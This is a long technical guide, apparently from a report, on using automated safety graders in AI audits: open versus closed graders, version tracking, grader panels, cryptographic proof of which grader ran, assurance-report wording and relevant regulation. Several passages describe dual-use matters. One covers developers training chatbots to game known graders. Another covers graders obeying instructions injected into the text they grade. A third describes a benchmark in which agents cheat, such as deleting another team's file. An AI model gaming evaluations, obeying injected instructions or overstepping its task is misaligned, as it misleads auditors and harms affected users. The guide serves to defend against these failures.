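On this evidence, an auditor shouldn't assume that a closed grader is better at grading ordinary text. The assumption is more reasonable where grading requires expertise, such as in chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about a year behind closed ones in general capability, based on data from 2025.

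Upkeep is a stronger argument for vendor-hosted graders. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good human labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Few auditors could pay for that many labels, let alone renew them as slang changes, but a vendor can spread the cost over all its customers. An open grader has been trained only on material from before its release. The auditor can add definitions of new terms to the grader's prompt, which helped the graders that Alloula and colleagues tested, but someone has to notice the new terms first.

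Some rubrics are also too dangerous to publish. A rubric for grading advice about chemical weapons has to specify which details would help someone make one, and an attacker could use that list. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most of the world, so an ordinary auditor can't assemble a set of them to test a grader.

Neither problem prevents a vendor from publishing error rates. In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a model card describing how its staff built and tested a classifier that detects such images. The card covers tests on stored and live data, performance by demographic group, trials by partners and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare move in a field where platforms have depended on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers. If a vendor can report error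 rates for images that nobody may share, it can also report them for violence or hate without revealing its rubric.

The remaining argument for keeping graders secret is that developers will train their models to pass a known test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. A developer with a copy of the grader can run it millions of times in private and reward a chatbot for every pass.

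Training a model to pass a grader requires only the grader's verdicts, so keeping the grader secret helps only if the developer can't query it. Any developer can sign up for Foundry's safety graders and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and a vendor can query its own grader as often as it likes. Secrecy is therefore a stronger reason to choose a closed grader from an independent body that limits access than to choose one on general sale. An auditor with an open grader can get some of the same protection by keeping the test prompts private and not naming the grader until the developer has committed to the version to be tested.

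### Ten requirements for a measuring tool

The case for open graders is based mainly on what happened to researchers who depended on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues use that history to derive five technical requirements (T1 to T5) and five governance requirements (G1 to G5) that a successor should meet. They wrote the requirements for toxicity research, but consider all except T3, T4 and G3 applicable to any measuring tool. The last column of the table applies their list to an open-weight grader on an auditor's own machine.

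| Requirement | What it asks for | Open-weight grader run by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version, with a record of the model, data and metric | Yes, if the auditor also fixes the prompt |
| T2 Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Only after testing on the kind of text under audit |
| T3 Contextuality | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Possible if the prompt includes them |
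| T4 Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree, instead of the model's confidence | Rarely |
| T5 Multilinguality | Separate validation for each language | The auditor has to do it |
| G1 Independence | Open-source code, no tie to a vendor, and separation from the tested system | Depends on who made the grader |
| G2 Transparency | Weights, training data and labelling rules open to outside audit | Weights, but often not the rest |
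| G3 Legitimacy | A definition of harm agreed with the people it affects, with disagreements preserved | Depends on who wrote the policy |
| G4 Accountability | Continuous audits, with published findings and fixes | Depends on the maker and its users |
| G5 Sustainability | Funding that doesn't depend on one source | The file survives, but updates may stop |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available toxicity classifier meets both T1 and T2. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherited Jigsaw's vague definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues fault OpenAI's moderation endpoint on both T1 and T2, partly because the model behind its alias can change. This criticism of the alias is a little harsh, since customers can request a dated snapshot, although they can't confirm that the snapshot stays the same.

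Their criticism of open graders such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma concerns the policy prompt, the text that defines harm for the grader. Whoever writes the prompt chooses that definition, and people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. An auditor can reword the policy, which changes the grader, and still report the results as "graded with Llama Guard".

An auditor can fix this easily by giving each prompt a version number and storing its hash. EleutherAI, a research group, does something similar with the tests in its open-source evaluation software. Contributors raise a test's version number whenever a change would break comparisons with earlier results, and record the date and what changed. T2 takes more work, because only human labels on the audited text can show where the grader stops being valid. Hartmann and colleagues assessed tools as their makers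 supply them and ran no tests of their own, so their conclusion doesn't rule out that a careful auditor could satisfy both requirements for a particular audit.

One recommendation for new projects is to use clearly versioned open-weight models instead of closed services, and to rely on human labels where possible. But open weights don't guarantee that a grader is independent of the vendor being audited. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, so an auditor who uses it on an OpenAI chatbot should still test whether it is biased toward models from the same family.

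### Open-weight graders in 2026

The most flexible open graders let the auditor supply the policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others use, change and redistribute it. The grader reads a written policy and reasons about the text before labelling it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* calls the release a preview and recommends the grader for subtle harms, for developers with few labelled examples, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. The grader can be slow and expensive to run on large volumes, and OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its own Safety Reasoner should examine.

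Llama Guard 4 uses the more traditional design, a standard list of hazards, although Meta describes it as customisable. It handles text and images. NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) gives its release date as 29 April 2025 and lists hazards including false information about voting procedures and the abuse of tools that run code. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 uses 13 categories based on a list from MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, according to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. The shared categories make its results easier to compare with MLCommons' own.

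Newer graders are smaller. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a grader from August 2026 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), small enough to run on one 16 GB graphics card. The auditor writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, and the score is based on the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". Shieldstral therefore doesn't write out any reasoning, which removes one source of random variation. Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open graders up to seven times its size, but the announcement doesn't compare it with closed graders.

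PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, has 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories at once. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, suggest choosing a grader by its accuracy on one's own policy, its cost, its speed, and how easily one can steer it when the policy changes. For an auditor, accuracy should usually come first, and speed matters less because an audit can run overnight. The 8-billion-parameter version of *RealGuard* (2026), a research grader, takes about 57 milliseconds per decision, so 100,000 answers would take about an hour and a half.

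The set-up around an open model can matter as much as the model. On one of the attack methods tested in *CourtGuard* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b caught 36% of the harmful cases with an ordinary grading prompt and 92% as part of a system with several agents. The version that OpenAI trained as a grader, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, caught 89%. A report therefore needs to include the exact prompt as well as the model's name to identify an open grader.

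Open graders can also follow instructions hidden in the text they grade. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The small safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model from which OpenAI made it. The test used chat, which OpenAI doesn't intend the grader for, but a chatbot's answer could contain a similar instruction. The auditor can check for this weakness by planting such instructions in a few answers known to be unsafe. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented material that doesn't match the policy, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the verdict followed the policy.

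An open grader keeps its advantages only if the auditor holds the model file and runs it. Chou and colleagues ran two of their three open models on a consumer graphics card and the third through Amazon's cloud service. An open-weight model on someone else's server becomes a vendor-hosted grader, because the host can change the software or settings and the auditor can't see which file it loaded. Even on the auditor's own machine, verdicts may vary when it is busy.

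### The grader behind AILuminate

AILuminate is the best-developed example of a closed grader run by an independent organization, MLCommons. It tests chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard and gives them one of five grades, starting at Poor. As of April 2025, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, it had 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. MLCommons' software sends the prompts to the chatbot and passes the answers to a private grader.

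MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes AILuminate's private grader as a combination of open safety graders that MLCommons trained further on its own rules. This probably makes it more accurate on those rules than any of the open graders alone. It may also have inherited some of their blind spots, so a developer who trains a chatbot to pass open graders could gain an advantage on AILuminate without seeing the private one.

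Developers can also practise on the private grader. When AILuminate launched, insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that the tested models had no advance access to the prompts or the grader. By April 2025, MLCommons offered an online practice test that used the private grader and very closely approximated the official result. The official prompts stayed secret, but a developer could still run the practice test on ten versions of a chatbot and submit the highest-scoring one, whose score may be partly due to the grader's mistakes. MLCommons could limit this by restricting the number of practice runs, or by having people label a sample of each chatbot's answers from the official test.

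Outsiders can't repeat the official test. They can run an offline version with the public practice prompts and an open grader such as Llama Guard, which MLCommons expects to perform broadly like the official one in most circumstances. If the two versions rank a set of chatbots differently, an outsider can't tell whether the grader or the prompts caused the difference.

In version 1.0, the grade depended on how a chatbot's number of violations compared with those of several reference models. This removes some of the effect of a strict or lenient grader, because a strict grader finds more violations in both the chatbot and the reference models. The comparison doesn't help if the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on different models, which is also why applying the same correction to every model can reverse a ranking. MLCommons warns that its results vary considerably, partly because of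 the choice of prompts and partly because automatic grading of subjective criteria is noisy.

MLCommons has a US tax status meant for trade associations, and its safety working group includes people from industry, universities and civil society. An auditor should ask whether staff of the tested companies can see the private grader or vote on changes to it. AILuminate is also limited in practice by its prompts, which are general-purpose and each a single message. A good grade is useful background when a retailer is choosing a model, but it can't replace testing the retailer's own chatbot in longer conversations.

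### Gray Swan's tracker

A newer example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and run new models on them, and the company says it publishes every result. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The front page doesn't explain how Gray Swan grades the answers, but it links to a methodology page, an independence policy, a changelog and a way to report errors. Before citing a score, an auditor should check the linked pages for the grader's version and its error rates against human labels.

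The grader matters more for some of the benchmarks than for others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. A program can confirm that the file is gone, but deciding whether an agent reached its goal in a way that defeats the purpose requires judgement, and graders may disagree.

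Small grading errors could also change the order at the top. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. If a grader wrongly flagged one more honest run in a hundred for Astra than for Sol, the order would reverse. The same error would hardly affect Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%.

The tracker's changelog for 2 December lists results for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan seems to be testing its own model alongside other companies' models. Readers should ask the same questions about that entry as about any grade a vendor gives its own product.

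### Proving which grader ran

When outsiders inspect a closed grader, their findings apply only to the version they saw. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make outside evaluators' access useful, now that key AI companies have agreed to grant it. Inspectors of a grader should publish its error rates and identify the exact version they tested. Customers also need to confirm that the vendor's server is still running that version, but none of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied offered a way to do so.

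Trusted hardware can supply the missing link. It uses a processor with a protected area that the server's other software can't read or alter.

1. The inspectors calculate a hash of everything that determines a verdict, including the model file, prompt, threshold, settings and software. They publish the hash beside the error rates.
2. The vendor loads the same files into the protected area.
3. The auditor sends a random number. The processor signs a statement that contains this number, a hash of what it has loaded, and a public encryption key for the protected area. The random number prevents the vendor from sending an old statement.
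4. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with the inspectors'.
5. The auditor encrypts each answer with the public key, so only the protected area can read it. The grader returns a signed message that contains the verdict and a hash of the answer.

The auditor still has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken the protection on several chips of this kind. The hash also has to cover everything that affects the grader's output. If the grader fetches its prompt from another server after the check, the vendor can change the prompt without changing the hash.

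A cryptographic proof replaces trust in the chip with mathematics.

1. The vendor publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights, prompt and settings. The string doesn't reveal them, but the vendor can't swap in different ones later without causing a mismatch.
2. The vendor writes the grader's whole calculation as a long list of equations that connect the answer, the hidden weights and the verdict. If the grader uses random choices, the equations have to fix those too, or the vendor could keep trying until it got a verdict it liked.
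3. For each answer, the vendor's software produces a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy every equation and lead to the stated verdict.
4. The auditor's software checks the proof without learning the weights. A proof of a false statement has a negligible chance of passing.

Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the grader, so proving every verdict of a large model may be impractical. The auditor can instead collect all the verdicts first and then demand proofs for a random sample. If 5% of the verdicts differ from what the committed grader would have given, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one that the vendor can't prove.

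Related methods are only beginning to appear in AI evaluation. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot in August 2026 that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. An auditor can ask a grader's vendor for a similar arrangement, but shouldn't count on getting it yet.

Signatures and proofs are useful because they link a grader's current verdicts to a version whose error rates someone has measured. Those rates apply only to text similar to the text used to measure them. Neither method shows that the grader is accurate, since a grader that passed every answer, however harmful, would also produce valid signatures and proofs.

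### Panels of several graders

An auditor who doesn't fully trust any one grader can use several and take a majority vote. If three graders are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, by the formula given earlier for repeated calls. But graders often make the same mistakes, because they are trained on similar data and the same texts are difficult for them. Yang and colleagues, whose study of grader versions also tested panels, account for this by letting the chance of error vary from item to item. When errors are strongly correlated, nearly all the graders get the difficult items wrong and the easy ones right, so a vote corrects few mistakes. The table applies their method to invented graders that are each wrong 20% of the time.

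| Correlation between errors | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 14.9% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 17.9% |
| 0.7 | 19.5% | 19.3% |

At a correlation of 0.7, adding four graders reduces the error rate by less than one percentage point. In Yang and colleagues' hardest test, repeated votes from the same model had correlations of about 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models and above 0.94 for Qwen's. Panels that mixed models from different makers also improved less than they would have if their errors were independent. Neither result concerns safety, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise found that combining graders didn't solve its hard cases. In *CourtGuard*, a vote among several agents built on gpt-oss-20b raised sensitivity on the attack method mentioned earlier only from 36% to 50%.

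Agreement within a panel can also give false confidence. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores with human scores for answers in Indian languages. When five models and three people rated whether the language was acceptable, the models agreed with one another about as much as the people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but the models agreed much less with the people (0.207). Averaging scores from more models brought the result closer to the models' consensus, not to the human one.

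The gap was much smaller for task quality, where raters could check an answer against definite requirements. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.418 with people's ratings, which had a correlation of 0.474 with one another. A panel is therefore more trustworthy for judging whether an answer includes a home address than whether a joke is hateful.

A panel is still useful for choosing which answers people should read, as in the labelling plan above. For a first screening, the auditor can flag an answer if any grader flags it. This catches more harmful answers but produces more false alarms. Three graders that each wrongly flag 3% of safe answers would together flag up to 9% of them.

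### Matching the arrangement to the use

The choice depends mostly on who must be able to check the result later and whether the developer could have trained against the grader.

| Use | Suitable arrangement | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding problems during development | Vendor's closed grader, or a small open one | A different grader and fresh human labels for the final test |
| One audit with a published defect rate | Open-weight grader run by the auditor | Human labels on a random sample; the exact prompt and file hash |
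| Following one product for several years | Open-weight grader, with the file kept | New labels at each audit, and an overlap period when replacing the grader |
| Choosing among general-purpose models | Closed grader run by an independent body | The grader's error rates for each maker; a test of the finished product |
| Comparing a vendor's models with its rivals' | Open-weight grader from a maker with no model in the comparison | A crossed test with other graders |
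| Grading material too dangerous or illegal to share | Closed grader that outsiders have inspected | Published error rates, and proof of execution if the vendor offers it |
| Subtle or disputed kinds of harm | A panel, to select answers for people to read | Several human reviewers, with their disagreements reported |

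## What an assurance report can say, and what contracts and rules should require

An auditor should decide what the report will claim before paying for any checks, because some claims need much more support than others. A list of harmful answers for the developer to fix needs very little support, while a statement that a chatbot meets a numerical limit needs nearly every check described so far.

### Four uses and the checks they need

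| Use of the grader | Minimum checks | If the vendor won't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding answers for people to read | People read every flagged answer that the report relies on | Carry on, and report only what people found |
| Following a trend | Anchor set before and after each run; old answers kept for regrading; new human labels at each audit | Regrade the old answers with the current version, or follow the trend with an open-weight grader |
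| Comparing systems | Human labels for each system; one grader version throughout; a crossed test if the grader's maker has a product in the comparison | Compare the human-labelled results, and give no ranking if they are too close |
| Deciding pass or fail | Error rates with an interval; a pilot for repeatability; an anchor set around the main run; limit and threshold fixed in advance | Let human labels set the figure, or give no verdict |

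The first use is undemanding because a person confirms each case, provided the report doesn't imply that the answers the grader passed were harmless.

A trend is reliable only if the grader's errors stay the same between audits, and a comparison is reliable only if they are the same for every system, so the checks concentrate on those conditions. A pass or fail decision depends on the actual rate, so even constant errors matter.

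Human labels can show how a grader behaved on the audited answers even if the vendor won't name the grader's version or disclose its prompt. It is much more damaging if the vendor forbids customers to measure the grader's errors or publish them, because readers then have no way to judge the reported figure. The auditor should check for such a ban before the work starts and choose another grader if there is one.

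### Two findings from one audit

The retailer's audit from the specimen record illustrates the difference between an overstated finding and a supportable one. (The retailer, the numbers and both findings are invented.) On 3 December, Foundry's violence grader flagged 24 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers. Two reviewers who couldn't see the verdicts read those 24 and a random 300 of the 976 that passed. They judged 18 of the 24 and 4 of the 300 to be violent under the retailer's written policy. The retailer's limit is 3%. In June the auditor had reported a defect rate of 4.1% from a grader with the same name, but hadn't kept the June answers or run an anchor set.

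The overstated finding reads:

> Independent testing with Microsoft's advanced AI evaluator confirms that the chatbot is safe. Only 2.4% of its responses were harmful, down from 4.1% in June and well within the 3% limit. Human experts reviewed the results.

The supportable finding is longer and less welcome to the client:

> The auditor tested release 4.2 on 500 ordinary customer questions and 500 attempts to provoke violent content. On 3 December 2026, Microsoft Foundry's violence evaluator, at its default threshold, flagged 24 of the 1,000 answers. Two reviewers read those 24 and a random sample of 300 of the other answers without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. They judged 18 of the flagged answers and 4 of the sampled unflagged answers to be violent. The auditor estimates that about 31 of the 1,000 answers were violent (95% interval: 23 to 47). The auditor cannot tell from this evidence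 whether release 4.2 meets the 3% limit. Microsoft does not disclose the evaluator's version, so the auditor cannot compare this result with June's.

The estimate of 31 is the 18 confirmed cases plus about 13 missed ones, because a rate of 4 in 300 implies about 13 in 976. The interval does not account for errors in the reviewers' labels, and it applies only to these 1,000 answers.

| Overstated wording | Supportable wording | Reason for the change |
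|---|---|---|
| "is safe" | "violent content" | The grader checked one kind of harm |
| "its responses" | "500 ordinary customer questions and 500 attempts to provoke" | Half the prompts were attacks, so the rate doesn't describe real customers |
| "2.4% … were harmful" | "flagged 24", then "about 31 … were violent" | Six flags were false alarms, and the grader missed an estimated 13 violent answers |
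| "down from 4.1% in June" | "cannot compare" | The grader may have changed, and the June answers are gone |
| "well within the 3% limit" | "does not settle" | The limit is 30 answers, and the interval runs from 23 to 47 |
| "Human experts reviewed the results" | "Two reviewers read those 24 and a random 300" | Readers need to know how many answers people read and whether they saw the verdicts |
| "Independent", "advanced" | The grader's maker, name, date and threshold | Readers can judge the grader's quality and its maker's interests for themselves |

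The sentence about human experts is the easiest to overlook because it is true. In *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, Loring and Baptista (2026) discuss a similar sentence, "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review," which appears in many AI policies and contracts. They point out that it may be accurate and still leave out who reviews the outputs and what the reviewer sees. In the retailer's case, "reviewed the results" would be just as true if someone had glanced at a spreadsheet of scores.

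An auditor can sometimes resolve an inconclusive finding by reading more answers. Reading the other 676, at a minute each, would take about eleven hours and would establish whether the chatbot met the limit on this test set, apart from any answers the reviewers disputed. An auditor who knew from the start that the client wanted a pass or a fail would have set aside the time for this.

### When to narrow the conclusion or give none

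When missing evidence affects a part of the conclusion that can be removed, the auditor should remove that part and keep the rest. The retailer's finding, for example, keeps the estimate but leaves out the trend. If the reviewers read only English, the finding should cover only English answers, even if the grader also scored some in Spanish. If the auditor has human labels for only one of two chatbots, the report can give that chatbot's result without ranking the two.

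The auditor should decline to give a defect rate or a verdict when a gap in the evidence prevents an answer to the main question. If the developer can't say which release the auditor tested, the conclusion can't be tied to a specific product. If the developer trained the chatbot against the grader and won't let outsiders read the answers, the measured defect rate could be far too low, and nobody could tell by how much. The same is true if the anchor set shows that the grader changed during the main run and there is no money for human labels.

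The auditor can still list the harmful answers that people confirmed, since those don't depend on the grader's error rates. The report should also explain why there is no overall conclusion. An auditor who withdraws quietly leaves the client free to hire someone less careful, so the agreement with the client should let the auditor disclose that an audit began and ended without a conclusion.

Financial auditors have fixed forms for both situations. Under International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion if the possible effect is material but confined to part of the accounts. If the effect could be material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion. Readers of accounts know what these forms mean, whereas an AI auditor has to explain the missing evidence in ordinary words each time.

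### How laboratories handle their instruments

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Its 2017 edition requires a laboratory to calibrate any instrument whose accuracy affects the validity of a result and to keep a record of each instrument, including its software version. The laboratory must also trace its measurements to a reference through an unbroken chain of calibrations and evaluate their uncertainty. Measuring a grader against human labels is a form of calibration, and the specimen record serves as the instrument record.

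The laboratory rules go further than most AI audits by requiring a laboratory to take a faulty instrument out of service and check whether the fault affected earlier results. If an auditor's anchor set shows that the grader has changed, the auditor should likewise review every report issued since the last normal anchor test and tell the clients whose figures may be wrong.

The other rule concerns verdicts. A laboratory that declares an item to be within a specification needs a decision rule, which sets out how measurement uncertainty counts towards the verdict. The retailer's audit shows why it matters to agree on the rule in advance:

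| Decision rule | Verdict on the retailer's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Compare the grader's raw count with the limit | Pass (2.4%) |
| Compare the best estimate with the limit | Fail (3.1%) |
| Pass only if the whole interval is within the limit, and fail only if all of it is above | No verdict (2.3% to 4.7%) |

An auditor who picked the rule after seeing the results could justify any of the three outcomes.

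Unlike a laboratory scale, which can be traced to the kilogram, a grader has to be calibrated against human judgments, and people disagree about harm. A grader's accuracy can also change with the style of the text, whereas a scale that weighs steel correctly will weigh flour correctly. And a developer can train a chatbot to get past a particular grader. So an annual calibration certificate, which is enough for many instruments, would give an auditor little evidence of how a grader performs on the next client's chatbot.

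### How financial auditors rely on others

ISA 620 covers auditors who rely on an expert in another field, such as a property valuer. The auditor evaluates whether the expert is competent and objective, and whether the expert's findings, methods, assumptions and source data are sound enough to use, but keeps sole responsibility for the opinion. An assurance report that said "Microsoft's evaluator found the chatbot safe" would fail that standard, because it would pass the judgement to the vendor.

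Under ISA 620, a financial auditor who gives a clean opinion normally doesn't mention an expert whose work they used, so that readers won't think the expert shares responsibility. This part of the standard shouldn't carry over to AI audits, where the report should name the grader and its maker and state that the conclusion is the auditor's own.

A grader is also harder to question than a valuer. A valuer can produce the working papers behind a figure, but a grader's explanation may not match what determined its verdict.

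ISA 402 deals with audits of companies that outsource work such as payroll. These companies' auditors often rely on a report by the provider's auditor. A type 1 report covers the description and design of the provider's controls on a given date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period.

A grader vendor could commission something like a type 2 report. The vendor's auditor would examine, over a year, who could change the model, prompt and threshold, whether the vendor recorded every change, and whether the served version matched the announced one. One report could serve every customer, including audit firms too small to get answers from a large vendor themselves. It would be most useful if it included error rates, since a grader could miss half the harm even if its vendor kept perfect records.

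These standards don't fit AI assurance exactly. ISA 402 covers services that the audited company uses, so it suits a developer who runs a vendor's grader in its own tests better than an auditor who uses one directly. Financial auditors can also lose their licences for careless work, whereas AI auditors have no comparable licence. Anyone who borrows from these standards should check for the latest text, because revisions to three of them were open for consultation in October 2026, according to *Compliance urged to respond to consultation on modernizing international audit standards* (Prickett, 2026).

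### Terms to seek from a vendor

An auditor can try to obtain by contract what the vendor doesn't offer by default. The periods below are suggestions.

| Term | What to ask for | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | The same model, prompt, policy text, threshold and filters from the pilot to the final report | Error rates that still apply during the main run |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of any change to those parts, with a version and a date; notice within a day after an urgent fix | Time to run the anchor set and regrade old answers |
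| Overlap | Old and new versions both available for 90 days | Separating changes in the grader from changes in the chatbot |
| Retention of logs | Time, request number, version and full verdict for each call, for as long as others rely on the report | Investigating a disputed verdict |
| Testing and publication | Permission to measure the grader's errors, separately for each maker's models, and publish them | Readers who can judge the grader |
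| Use of the auditor's text | No training on it | An anchor set that stays a fair test |

A 90-day overlap could begin and end between two yearly audits, so the auditor has to regrade the stored answers when the notice arrives.

These terms need to be worded as carefully as a finding. "The vendor will notify customers of material changes" lets the vendor decide what is material, and a vendor might honestly consider a reworded definition of "threat" too minor to mention. A better clause lists the grader's parts and requires notice of every change to them. The publication clause should let the vendor comment on the error rates before the auditor publishes them, since this may catch the auditor's mistakes, but it should not let the vendor block publication.

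Vendors have reasonable objections to some of this. A fixed snapshot keeps its known faults, running two versions costs money, and logs of harmful text are a privacy risk. The auditor can offer to pay for running both versions and can accept urgent security fixes as long as the vendor discloses them. The vendor can log a hash of each text instead of the text itself, as long as the auditor keeps the original, so that the hash can prove which text received which verdict.

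A small auditor is unlikely to persuade Microsoft to change its standard terms. The client may have more success, because a large retailer's cloud contract can be worth far more to the vendor than any audit. If the auditor can get only one term, it should be permission to test and publish, since human labels can make up for the lack of most of the others. Running an open-weight grader on the auditor's own machine provides the snapshot, the overlap and the logs without negotiation, though the grader's licence still applies.

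### Three triggers for disclosure

Individually negotiated contracts protect only the customers who can get them. Abraham and Bucknall propose a general rule to replace the phrases "material change" and "substantial modification" in current frameworks. The rule has three triggers, each with its own duty. They wrote it for AI systems in general, and the last column applies it to graders with invented examples.

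| Trigger | What sets it off | What the vendor has to do | Example for a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full | A new model behind the grader misses twice as many threats |
| Drift | A measurable shift, beyond a calibrated limit, in responses to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation | Severity scores on a fixed set of texts fall by half a level |
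| Component | A change to a part such as a system prompt, classifier, routing policy or computing budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period | The vendor rewrites the grader's instructions on verbal threats |

The numerical thresholds in the proposal are only illustrations, and setting real ones would be contentious. The component trigger needs no threshold, because a vendor knows when it has edited a prompt, even if it believes the edit changed nothing. This makes it the most useful of the three triggers for graders, whose verdicts can change without any change to the model.

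The component trigger could produce too many notices. If each new fingerprint that Ristea and Mavroudis recorded reflected a routing change, customers would get so many notices that they would soon stop reading them. A vendor could combine the component trigger with the drift trigger by logging every change publicly but notifying customers only when verdicts on a fixed set of texts have also changed.

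Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a vendor could keep its system stable on a fixed set of reference tests while it drifts on other inputs. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to private ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem.

Disclosure is also of limited use if customers are not allowed to check it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to be open about their methods, have no commercial intent, and notify the provider within a fixed period.

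The condition about commercial intent would be a problem for auditors, whom it is partly meant to protect, because most of them are paid. Requiring only that the tester not sell a competing product would exclude rivals and still cover auditors.

### What current rules require

| Rule | Legal force | Outside audit or evaluation | Where a grader would come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Yearly, for large frontier developers | The auditor's account of methods and evidence |
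| New York's RAISE Act | Law; in effect from 1 January 2027 | Not required | The developer's own risk assessments |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act | Expected for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Standards for the quality of evaluations |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | "Monitoring" and "detection" |

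None of these sets an acceptable error rate for a grader.

#### Illinois and New York

Three states have frontier AI laws (California, Illinois and New York), and only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have an established body of standards under that name, but no equivalent exists for safety graders, so the first auditors will largely have to choose their own.

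The audit covers compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risk (DLA Piper, 2026). The law defines catastrophic risk by events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had followed its plan without concluding anything about how often its chatbot gives harmful answers. The law would not cover the retailer's chatbot at all.

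The version of the bill that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains more detail on audits, which readers should check against the enacted text, Public Act 104-0538. It doesn't mention graders in its audit provisions, but several of them affect how an auditor could use one:

- The report has to describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed. An auditor can use this requirement to justify a full grader record and its error rates.
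- The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. Nothing similar applies to the grader's maker, so an auditor could meet the rule while using the developer's own grader.
- The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Redactions could remove the grader's details if the developer considers them trade secrets, although it would have to describe and justify them as far as it could.
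- The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read material on its premises.

The last provision conflicts with good practice for graders, because an auditor who can't take the raw answers away can't regrade them next year. One solution is for the developer to keep a sealed copy and the auditor to keep its hash, so that both can later confirm the answers haven't changed. The bill requires the developer to keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, but not the answers and verdicts behind it. The auditor should make sure the contract requires the developer to keep those for the same period.

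The Senate's version also lets the developer decide what "substantially modified" means, but the developer's framework has to explain how it determines when a modified model needs new disclosures. A company could adopt Abraham and Bucknall's triggers in its framework without waiting for the law to change.

#### The EU's Code of Practice and NIST's guidance

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluations must meet standards of validity and reproducibility, and reproducibility is hard to achieve with a grader that the vendor can change without notice.

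Signatories also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five are enough to show what a test looked like, but not to check the grading. If a grader got 5% of its verdicts wrong, five random samples would include at least one error only 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The AI Office would learn much more by asking for a few hundred samples, each with the grader's verdict and the human label.

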